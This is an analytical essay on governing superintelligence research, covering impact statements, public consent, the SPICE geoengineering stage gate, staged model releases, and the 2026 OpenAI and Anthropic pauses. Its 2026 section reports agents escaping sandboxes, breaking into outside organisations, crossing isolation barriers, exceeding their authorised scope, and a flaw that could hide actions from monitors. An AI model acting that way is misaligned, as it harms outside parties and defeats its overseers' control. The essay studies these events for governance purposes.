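In 2020 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried to make reflection routine by requiring a broader impact statement in every paper, covering "potential nefarious uses and the consequences of failure". *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment* (Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford, 2020) examined the statements in 35 accepted papers that were already online.

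The weaker impact statements avoided the question in several ways. One described both the paper and its likely impact as "theoretical and conceptual in nature". Others assigned responsibility to the engineers or users who would later apply the work, or treated adoption of the method as a benefit in itself. Some recognised harm only in connection with war, government or mass disaster, which left out people who might lose a job or be harmed by a false label. Better statements considered several affected groups and acknowledged uncertainty, and a few examined whether a safeguard could itself do damage.

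Boyarskaya and her co-authors do not report how often each fault occurs, and papers that appeared early may not represent the whole conference. Their paper does give a good example of why "my work is general" is a poor excuse. Developers first built sentiment classifiers, programs that judge the feeling in a text, to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent.

A requirement that applies to each paper separately also has a limit that better writing cannot remove, because no single paper builds superintelligence. A thousand authors could each truthfully say that their contribution was small, and none would have to consider the combined effect of their work.

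In 2021 the conference replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist, which includes a question on whether the authors have discussed possible negative effects on society. A checklist takes less effort to complete and review, but Boyarskaya and colleagues had warned that even well-researched checklists tend to be general and can narrow the range of harms people imagine.

### What SIPRI asks of AI researchers

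Boulanin and colleagues want peer reviewers to do some of this work again. They recommend that academics use reviews, calls for papers and prizes to draw attention to the later consequences of research, and that universities consider responsible practice when they promote staff. They also want professors to have students discuss in technical classes how others could misuse their work, and to bring students together with lawyers and social scientists. The proposal on promotion looks the most promising, since researchers have more reason to reflect carefully when their careers depend on it than when they are filling in a form.

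Under the recommendations, companies should publish their methods of assessing risk and let approved outsiders test models with the safety restrictions off. States should pay for independent testing, and international organisations should coordinate the methods. The recommendations draw on workshops and discussions between 2022 and 2025, and more than 200 experts contributed to the project.

The SIPRI researchers argue that responsible innovation helps against every kind of AI risk, so experts can act without agreeing on which risk is worst. This holds for testing and education but not for the purpose of the research, because people who want superintelligence and people who want it never to exist cannot both get what they want. A laboratory could adopt all of the researchers' recommendations without ever reconsidering its goal.

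They look more closely at how experts come to worry about one danger rather than another. AI specialists tend to favour scenarios close to their own work. Fear of losing control of AI comes mostly from the Global North, while experts who study or live in the Global South often put present inequality and ecological disruption first. By some accounts, philanthropists gave $110–130 million in 2024 for work on speculative existential risks from AI. The project's own survey shows how much the people who write the questions can influence the results. Of the 15 experts who rated political misuse of AI, 14 gave it the highest level of concern, but the survey covered only misuse, so nobody could rank loss of control above it.

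Even sincere commitment does not guarantee that an organisation will act on a concern. In *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026) interviewed 14 people who design or govern AI systems for combating human trafficking. Although they were all working on the same problem, their professions and institutions affected which harms they noticed and which they could address. Some concerns shaped the finished system, while others were reduced or left out. The sample is small and comes from another field, but doubts about the goal of superintelligence could easily be lost in the same way in a laboratory where many people share them and nobody has the job of raising them.

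### Benefits for everyone, decisions by whom

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which developers should create superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals.

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, went on to ask what policy should aim at if superintelligence is coming this century, which they assume rather than argue. They try to stay neutral between moral and political views. Suppose that someone now gives economic equality a weight of X. They ask how that weight should change under the special circumstances Y that superintelligence would bring, and they write the new weight as f_Y(X). They call this a "vector field" approach, because it gives people in many starting positions a direction in which to move. It yields twelve aims:

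| Area | Policy aims |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Reach safe superintelligence and deliver its benefits soon; develop safety techniques and encourage caution; be able to stabilise the world if a failure of coordination would otherwise be catastrophic; avoid chaos and conflict |
| Allocation | Give everyone exposed to the risk a share of the benefit; spend at least a tiny fraction of vast wealth on causes that few people oppose; avoid needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
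| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinate the creation of new beings |
| Process | Govern with wisdom and technical understanding; be able to act fast or slow developments down; adapt laws and norms to new circumstances |

The argument for universal benefit is that superintelligence would impose risk on everyone. Even a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the danger, so fairness entitles her to a share of the gains. If the world economy grew by a factor of 50 to 75, only 5% of its output would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year.

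The girl would be compensated if the project went well, but she would have no say in whether it went ahead. The table also contains an answer to the question of purpose, since its first aim includes the eventual development of safe superintelligence. Someone who rejects that goal would not consider the table neutral.

The twelve aims do not include public participation, but Bostrom and colleagues list only what superintelligence would make more important than usual, so the omission is not a rejection. They suggest that superintelligence could weaken the case for participation, for instance if a machine could learn what people prefer without asking them. It could also undermine consent if a "super-persuader" could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that consent might then count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser. If they are right about consent, the public has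 to decide on superintelligence before it exists, since agreement obtained afterwards might be worth very little.

### Whose values define the catastrophe

A promise to benefit all humanity also requires someone to say what counts as a benefit. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, argue that the definitions used in existential-risk research are based on one group's answer. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers extinction and any other drastic and lasting loss of the potential for "desirable future development". People have to agree on what is desirable before they can agree on whether such a loss has happened.

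Bostrom also classifies any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. He defines technological maturity as close to the highest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp point out that this classification puts a humanity that lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technical progress in the same category as one that died in a nuclear war.

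They trace this to a combination of three beliefs. Transhumanism values exploring posthuman ways of living, and total utilitarianism seeks the greatest total well-being. Longtermism holds that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism holds that it is the top one. Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people accept all three. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. This evidence is thin because neither survey asked the general public about catastrophe, and Cremer and Kemp themselves call for more research on what people want from the far future.

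The definition of catastrophe directly affects policy on superintelligence. Someone who counts technological stagnation as a catastrophe has a strong reason to build superintelligence eventually, while someone who cares only about human survival may prefer that nobody ever try.

Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of extinction from theories about why extinction is bad or which societies are good, and having a wider public judge the policies the field recommends. The separation should work well for extinction, because an analyst can estimate its likelihood without picturing an ideal future. It works less well for a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, because recognising such a loss requires some view of what was worth having. Their criticism does not show that the fear of extinction is unfounded, and they accept that an unrepresentative view may be correct.

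### The Statement on Superintelligence and the polls

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with AI risk, published a statement that puts the question of purpose to people outside the laboratories. Its signatories want superintelligence development prohibited until most scientists agree that developers will do it safely and keep the result under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would therefore continue if scientists agreed that a design was safe but the public did not want it. The full text is in the institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

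Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and the political strategist Steve Bannon among the signatories. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* counted more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The total later passed 50,000, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

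Hinton and Bengio helped create modern machine learning, so their signatures are an example of researchers questioning the purpose of their own field. The total number of signatures is weaker evidence of public opinion, because a petition records only those who agree.

The institute also commissioned a survey, which it published three days before the statement. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports answers that 2,000 US adults gave between 29 September and 5 October. In the institute's longer analysis (Future of Life Institute, 2025), nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. A comment under plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 64% felt superhuman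 AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and 5% supported the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

The wording probably increased support. "Slow, heavily regulated" and "fast, unregulated" each combine a speed with a legal regime, so someone who wants rapid progress under strict rules fits neither description. "Until safety is proven" is also easy to support when nobody says what would count as proof or what people would give up by waiting. Earlier American polls on pausing some AI research give an idea of how much wording matters. YouGov found 58–61% in favour, depending on the phrasing, while a survey that briefly mentioned the views of technology leaders who opposed a pause estimated 51% in favour and 25% against. Different samples may explain part of the gap, but supporters outnumbered opponents each time.

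People can give these answers and still have milder feelings about AI in general. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that US adults have mixed views of AI's implications. A person can welcome AI in medicine, for example, without wanting a machine that surpasses everyone.

A poll cannot show what people would think after hearing the arguments. Brundage saw more serious engagement in Our Driverless Futures, a series of public discussions in the United States and elsewhere, but it was about driverless cars. A forum on superintelligence could follow NASA's design, with a representative sample and anonymous answers from experts who disagree. The link to a decision would be harder to reproduce, because NASA could choose among its own options, whereas no AI company has to follow the advice of a citizens' forum.

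### What public consent would require

The statement does not specify whose buy-in counts or how strong it must be. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a unanimous American vote would leave out most of the people at risk, including the girl in Azerbaijan. Requiring worldwide unanimity would give every person a veto, and hardly any public project could pass. A workable rule would lie in between, perhaps the agreement of a large majority of governments, along with forums of randomly chosen citizens in every region. Even that would be a poor measure of what people want in countries whose governments do not answer to them.

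A decision not to build superintelligence also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence might soon lead to medicine that stops ageing, so someone who dies during a long delay may lose the chance of a much longer life. A prohibition would keep the option of building superintelligence later, whereas extinction would end every option, but people who die in the meantime would not benefit from a later decision to build. The need for consent therefore does not automatically favour prohibition, and the public would still have to compare the risks of building superintelligence with those of prohibiting it.

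People not yet born cannot vote, and nobody knows what they would choose. Others can speak for them, as official representatives of future generations already do in some countries, but those representatives could claim almost unlimited authority. Cremer and Kemp cite an estimate by Bostrom that the future could hold 10^58 happy simulated lives. If each counted equally, these future people would outvote the living on every question. Digital minds raise a similar problem for ordinary elections, because anyone able to copy a voter could create a majority.

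A more modest form of representation would protect only what almost any future person would need, such as a habitable world and the freedom to make their own choices. This supports caution about irreversible steps without deciding whether later generations should want superintelligence. It also limits how much the present public can approve. Voters could approve one increase in capability and wait to see the results before approving the next, provided developers could still stop.

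## Responsiveness: whether research can be slowed, redirected or stopped

In 2011, British scientists had to satisfy an outside panel before they could test climate-engineering equipment outdoors, and the test never took place. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten developed their framework using this geoengineering project, Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering (SPICE). The case shows fairly clearly what it takes to stop research, which helps in judging the pauses that AI developers announced in 2026.

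### The SPICE stage gate

The SPICE researchers were studying whether spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere could cool the Earth as a volcanic eruption can. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for around two years (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013, *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research*). For the outdoor test, a helium balloon would have held up a hose one kilometre long. According to Scientific American's *Canceled*, the team planned to pump about 150 litres of water through it and compare the movement of the balloon and hose with computer models. That was too little water to affect the climate.

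The main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, required the test to pass a stage gate, a review that a project must pass before its next phase may begin. The panel included atmospheric scientists, engineers, social scientists and an adviser to an environmental group. It was independent of the team, and it advised the UK's research councils on whether the test should go ahead and on what conditions, as Fondazione Bassetti (2013) describes. Stelzer (2020), in *Responsible Innovation and Climate Engineering*, quotes the five criteria, which in plainer words required that:

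1. the test was safe, and the team had identified the main risks and managed them to an acceptable level;
2. the test complied with the relevant regulations;
3. the team would explain the nature and purpose of SPICE clearly to everyone concerned, so that they could have a balanced discussion;
4. the team had described future uses and effects of the technology, and had arranged to review them as new information came in;
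5. the team had found ways to learn what the public and interested groups thought of those future uses.

The panel found that the team had met the first two criteria, on safety and legality, but needed to do more on the other three. The funder postponed the test because of what it might lead to, and the team revised its communication plan and consulted more widely in the meantime.

The consultation consisted of 29 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Most participants agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but still thought it contentious. "The purpose was the problem," one of them said. The researchers had picked people with critical but constructive views and then others whom those people recommended, so the interviews do not measure public opinion. In separate discussions with members of the public, nearly all the participants were willing to let the test proceed,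 but very few were comfortable with actually using the particles. More than 50 organisations signed a petition to cancel it.

In May 2012 the team cancelled the test and kept to laboratory work and simulations. In a statement published by the Science Media Centre, Matthew Watson, the project's leader, first cited the lack of any international agreement on such research. *A charter for geoengineering* reports that he also described a possible conflict of interest over a patent application as a decisive factor. Peter Davidson, a consultant who had advised the workshop that led to SPICE, had applied for the patent with Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project. Some of the team had only recently found out. Watson (2012) also wrote that postponing the test again would amount to cancelling it, because the results would be less useful to the modellers as the project neared its end. Physics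 World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* reports that, according to the team, the funder had still not approved the test.

So the panel did not end the experiment by itself. It caused a delay, during which opposition grew and the patent became known, and all the project partners then agreed to cancel. Still, the case suggests four things to look for when someone claims that research can be stopped:

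- Criteria set in advance, so that nobody can lower the bar after seeing the results.
- Independent judges, who lose nothing if the project stops.
- Power to halt, which in this case came from the funder's control of the money.
- Public reasons, so that outsiders can check whether the decision followed the criteria.

Stelzer is less impressed, because he thinks it is far from clear how much of the development of climate engineering the wider public should control. He would rather have experts assess the ethics and recommend a decision. He also notes that the cancellation slowed field tests in general. A later American project, SCoPEx, planned to release 100 grams of calcium carbonate from a balloon 20 km up, but Harvard University ended it in 2024 without releasing any. If we ever need to reflect sunlight, we may lack the knowledge these experiments would have produced. Stopping an AI project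 could likewise prevent the discovery of a useful medicine or safety method. The four-part checklist still works if experts make the recommendation, as Stelzer prefers, because a panel made up only of experts can be independent and publish its reasons.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019. The model could continue a passage of text so fluently that the company worried about its use for fake news, impersonation and spam. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February, it published only the smallest of four versions, which had 124 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). It released two larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

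OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 and used the intervals to gather evidence with outside partners. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports that readers in a Cornell University survey gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the next largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it released the full model.

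A staged release makes sense because nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have copied it. OpenAI explained its reasons publicly, in more detail than most developers did at the time. But it had not said in advance how much misuse would make it withhold the next version, and its academic partners could test the model but not veto its publication. OpenAI also had limited control over whether such a model became public. In August, two graduate students released a model the same size as the full GPT-2, which they had built from OpenAI's published description.

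The stages also applied only to publication. OpenAI had finished training GPT-2 before the first stage, and the process gave nobody a say over whether the company should train a more capable successor. That is a large omission for superintelligence research, since an AI system may be dangerous inside the laboratory, before anyone decides whether to release it.

### How a conditional commitment works

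Developers began to cover this earlier period in 2023, when Anthropic published the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Such safety frameworks consist mostly of conditional commitments, which are promises to take a stated precaution if a stated capability or warning sign appears. People who disagree about the future of AI can still agree on these commitments. For example, someone who thinks AI will never be able to attack a power grid can still agree on what a company should do if it can.

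OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework*. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI's staff test a model's skills, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. One of the framework's thresholds has been through this whole process. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. At the High level, one step below, safeguards must be ready before release. At the Critical level, they must also cover development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

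On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity risk, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced requests about hacking, and kept the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers.

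Because of the commitment, the finding changed who could use Astra and for what. But OpenAI set the threshold, measured the model against it and approved the safeguards that allowed the release. None of these decisions required outside approval, though an outsider might agree with all of them.

Thresholds can also be disputed and evaded, as the SPICE researchers noticed in their own field. Some scientists had proposed leaving geoengineering experiments alone if their environmental effects stayed below a set level. Stilgoe and colleagues reply that the public will not find such a threshold credible by itself, because people will disagree about where to set it and may object to the purpose of research on either side of it. They also point to E-PEACE, an outdoor experiment on cloud formation that was relevant to geoengineering but was not labelled as such, and so avoided some of the attention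 that SPICE received. A laboratory could similarly avoid a capability threshold for AI by making a system more powerful in ways that the tests do not measure.

A developer can also change its promise to pause. Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it replaced this with a version under which it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One argument for the change is that if a careful developer pauses and a careless one does not, the leading model may be less safe. But the new condition depends on rivals' progress as well as on how dangerous the model is, and developers are most tempted to cut corners when competition is closest.

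### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Over the following months, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped parts of their work.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused some of their research, but not all of it. In its first pause, in August, OpenAI suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic's models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. On 31 August, the company announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

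OpenAI's next pause was broader. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training task. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and said it would resume when it was confident it had further safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

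During an 11-day pause in training its frontier models, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its systems for monitoring and shutdown. It resumed training on 1 October.

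OpenAI said that the agents had found no way onto the internet that they could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which does not rule out harder routes. On 22 October METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI did not announce the resumption of training until 23 October, three weeks after it happened.

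Anthropic's next delay was to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. In an essay of 30 November, Amodei wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. By the company's own account, the delay did not follow an incident. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions, and the security of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to run it. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

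The company redirected staff as well as postponing work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei thought this number was typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If he is right, a rival that has not searched as hard is probably training its models on systems with a similar number of flaws.

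Another measure applies directly to AI that does AI research. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. This resembles a stage gate between model generations, although a fixed wait is not itself a test that a model can fail. Two weeks may be enough to notice crude misbehaviour, but probably not to find a fault that appears only in long projects.

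### Proposals to pace development

Both companies say that they cannot go much further alone. OpenAI wrote in its statement of 30 November that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and cited its September pause as an example of the drawbacks. If two laboratories each think a three-month pause would be wise but fear that the other would use the time to pull ahead, both may keep training even though each would prefer that both stopped. An agreement can solve this only if each laboratory can check that the other is complying.

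In June 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that OpenAI had asked for an international body that could slow AI development. In September, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to place outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinate the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators regardless of what others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

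In his November essay, Amodei went further and called for legislation. Under his proposal, companies would have to assess the risks before they trained a new frontier model or used one internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the model, and regulators could block internal training as well as commercial release. The law would also require evaluators with employee-like access, limit recursive self-improvement and include measures to control the pace of development. Of the proposals, this is the closest to the SPICE stage gate, because someone outside the project could block the work before it began. Until such a law exists, evaluators depend on the company for access, and the White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary.

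The OpenAI statement, published a few hours after Amodei's essay, focuses on where to set the thresholds. It builds on a 22 November essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to agree on measures of progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Altman and Brockman therefore want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning whether developers can reliably follow what a model is doing. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. On this view, success in alignment research would not by itself justify building the most capable system possible.

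For the measure of capability they favour perplexity, supplemented by other evaluations. Perplexity can be calculated from the probability p_i that a model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that really came next in a text of N pieces:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p_i)

If the model gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations each time. A better model has a lower score. The measure is attractive because it changes smoothly as models improve, whereas an exam can't measure further improvement once a model gets full marks.

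But the perplexity score depends on the test text and on how a developer divides text into pieces. InfoCom reports that Pachocki accepts that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A laboratory could therefore stay on the permitted side of a perplexity threshold and still make its system much more capable by letting it reason for longer. E-PEACE illustrates this loophole. OpenAI has published its own scores over time, which is a useful start, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also does not specify what role governments would play.

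### Responsiveness or self-judgement

On a favourable reading of 2026, developers did what responsible innovation requires by stopping when they learned something alarming, even though stopping set them back. Amodei says that leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. OpenAI gave up a planned product release. Its pause also led to repairs in software that many other organisations use, including a fix for a flaw in the compression tool Brotli that could have let attackers run their own code.

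Anthropic's November delay is better evidence for this reading than OpenAI's September pause. Almost any company would stop a system that had just escaped its test environment, if only to avoid lawsuits and angry customers. Anthropic acted without such an incident, and its own policy probably would not have required the delay, because a company a few months ahead of its rivals can easily say that it has no significant lead. But the evidence that the delay happened as described comes from Anthropic's chief executive, who published it with a proposal for laws that would bind his competitors.

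On the less favourable reading, the companies were judging themselves. Set against the SPICE checklist, the two most substantial pauses look like this:

| | SPICE field test | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria set in advance | Five, of which three concerned purpose, future uses and public views | OpenAI's own confidence in its safeguards | A "higher standard of safety" and a target date |
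| Independent judges | An outside panel | METR and Redwood reported flaws but had not verified the repairs | Anthropic applied its own standard |
| Power to halt | The research funder, and the team itself | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Public reasons | Published criteria and a statement from the project's leader | A report on the pause, and an account of the restart three weeks late | An essay by the chief executive |

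The companies do best at giving public reasons and worst at using independent judges. The repairs and staff changes were substantial, so it would be unfair to conclude that the pauses were only for show. But a company that decides for itself when it is safe enough to continue will be under the most pressure to do so when a rival is about to overtake it. The longest of these pauses lasted weeks, and all of them happened while the companies were at or near the front of the field, so they are little evidence of whether either company would stop for a year, or stop while it was behind.

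SPICE was also much easier to stop, because it was publicly funded, used only 150 litres of water, and had no competitor preparing to fly a balloon first. The case therefore does not support expecting AI companies to behave like a small university project. It is fairer to compare SPICE with the proposals, which are meant to provide what the companies lack: thresholds agreed in advance, outside evaluators and, in Amodei's version, a regulator with the power to refuse.

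Even those proposals cover mainly the first two of the five SPICE criteria, safety and legality. The balloon test met both but was still delayed, because the panel also wanted to know what the technology was for and what people thought of that purpose. To meet the same standard, an AI laboratory would describe, before a training run, what it expected the next system to make possible, including the automation of the laboratory's own research, and would give people outside the company time to object. OpenAI says society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but it did not wait for that decision in any of its pauses.

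Anthropic's planned start in January will be a modest test of which reading is more accurate. If outside evaluators think the safeguards are not ready by then, the company will have to decide whether to follow their judgement or its own.

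## The order in which technologies are developed

Differential technology development means influencing the order of inventions across whole fields of research so that protective ones arrive before dangerous ones. Anthropic applied the same reasoning on a smaller scale in November 2026, when it postponed its next, more capable model and moved staff to safety and security work.

### From Bostrom's proposal to risk-sensitive innovation

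Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that a ban could not stop people from developing a technology with large commercial potential, because many independent states would have to enforce it and some laboratories would escape notice. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, since a few violations do limited harm, but a single violation might be fatal with self-copying robots of the kind Drexler imagined.

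Governments can still affect how fast each technology develops and which comes first. Bostrom wanted them to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies. In biology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons for as long as possible.

Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too easily. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), he points out that the locks on a house won't stop a determined burglar but are still worth having.

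Twenty years after Bostrom's paper, a group of mostly Oxford researchers brought the idea into responsible innovation. In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs, Swett, Dafoe and Sandberg called it "a responsible innovation principle". They argued that responsible innovation had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time. The SPICE panel, for example, judged a single balloon test. A funder that followed the principle would look at its whole portfolio, and might pay for instruments to detect secret climate engineering before paying for any balloons.

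The principle extends two of the four dimensions of responsible innovation. Anticipation now includes how technologies will affect one another, and responsiveness now includes funding work in one field to address a danger in another. The principle adds much less to reflexivity and inclusion, because it does not settle who decides which technologies are dangerous. Sandbrink and colleagues made a more modest claim in a later revision, describing the approach as "one lens" for finding policy options, which would then need wider consideration, and not as a substitute for responsible innovation. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), also gave the approach a new name.

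### Three kinds of risk-reducing technology

The researchers distinguish safety, defensive and substitute technologies. The last AI example in this table is hypothetical.

| Kind | How it reduces risk | Example from another field | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the dangerous technology itself | Carbon capture at a coal power station | Alignment methods |
| Defensive technology | Protects people without changing the dangerous technology | Vaccines against an engineered virus | Tools that repair flaws in a power grid's software before attackers find them |
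| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power in place of coal | A specialised model that predicts the shapes of proteins, in place of a general agent that can run a laboratory |

Substitutes may be the hardest of these to promote in AI. A drug company might be content with a specialised model in place of a general one, but a developer whose goal is superintelligence wants the generality.

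A protective technology also has to be in use to reduce risk. In the 1960s American engineers developed permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sandberg notes in his chapter *Differential Technology Development* that the armed forces resented the locks, introduced them slowly and may have set the codes to all zeros.

### Foreseeing effects and changing the timing

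To apply the principle, people must be able to foresee roughly what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg's chapter draws partly on their joint work and gives examples of success and failure.

Some attempts to foresee the effects of a technology have failed badly. Hiram Maxim said that his machine gun would make war impossible. Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his research on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military use for it. American engineers translated his book and used it in developing the stealth bomber. But long before anyone built a nuclear weapon, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones.

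Sandberg thinks foresight is more reliable when the danger follows from a defining feature of the technology, or when the technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly. AI only partly meets these conditions. Language models improved gradually enough for people to expect their use in scams, but new models can spread very quickly, as Lazar pointed out. Sandberg also warns that the effects of general-purpose technologies are especially hard to judge, and superintelligence would be the most general of all.

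He estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more. He considers them poor precedents, because both belonged to arms races and consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a better precedent. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% each time the total number shipped has doubled, so ten doublings reduce it to about 11% of the original price. Persistent investment paid for the early doublings, when solar power was still uncompetitive.

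Solar power was also an unusually suitable case, since anyone can measure a panel's price and output. Sandberg borrows three conditions for a successful technological fix from Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson: it acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it worked, and it improves on an existing technical core. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers does well on all three. Alignment does worse, especially on the second, because a model that behaves well in every test may still behave badly elsewhere.

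Speeding up protective research has a large advantage over banning dangerous research because it does not require everyone to agree. If any of ten laboratories could release a dangerous organism, a misjudgement by one of them would be enough to cause harm. A protective project, however, can go ahead if only one funder recognises its value. If ten funders each have an independent 30% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one supports the project is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

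### What a shorter gap is worth

A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the order matters. Suppose that a dangerous AI capability carries a 2% chance of disaster every year until its safeguard arrives, and that the safeguard then removes the danger completely. If the gap between them is g years, the chance of disaster is:

P = 1 − 0.98^g

A five-year gap gives about 9.6%, and a two-year gap about 4.0%. Delaying the capability and the safeguard by the same amount leaves the gap, and therefore the result, unchanged. Delaying only the capability by six weeks, the minimum length of Anthropic's postponement, would lower the five-year figure by about 0.2 percentage points. In this model, a pause therefore helps only to the extent that work on the safeguard continues.

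Real safeguards are seldom perfect. If this one only cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.5%, the chance of disaster over the first twenty years would be about 16% with a five-year gap and 12% with a two-year gap. With the two-year gap, most of the risk comes after the safeguard has arrived, so improving the safeguard could reduce the risk more than developing it sooner.

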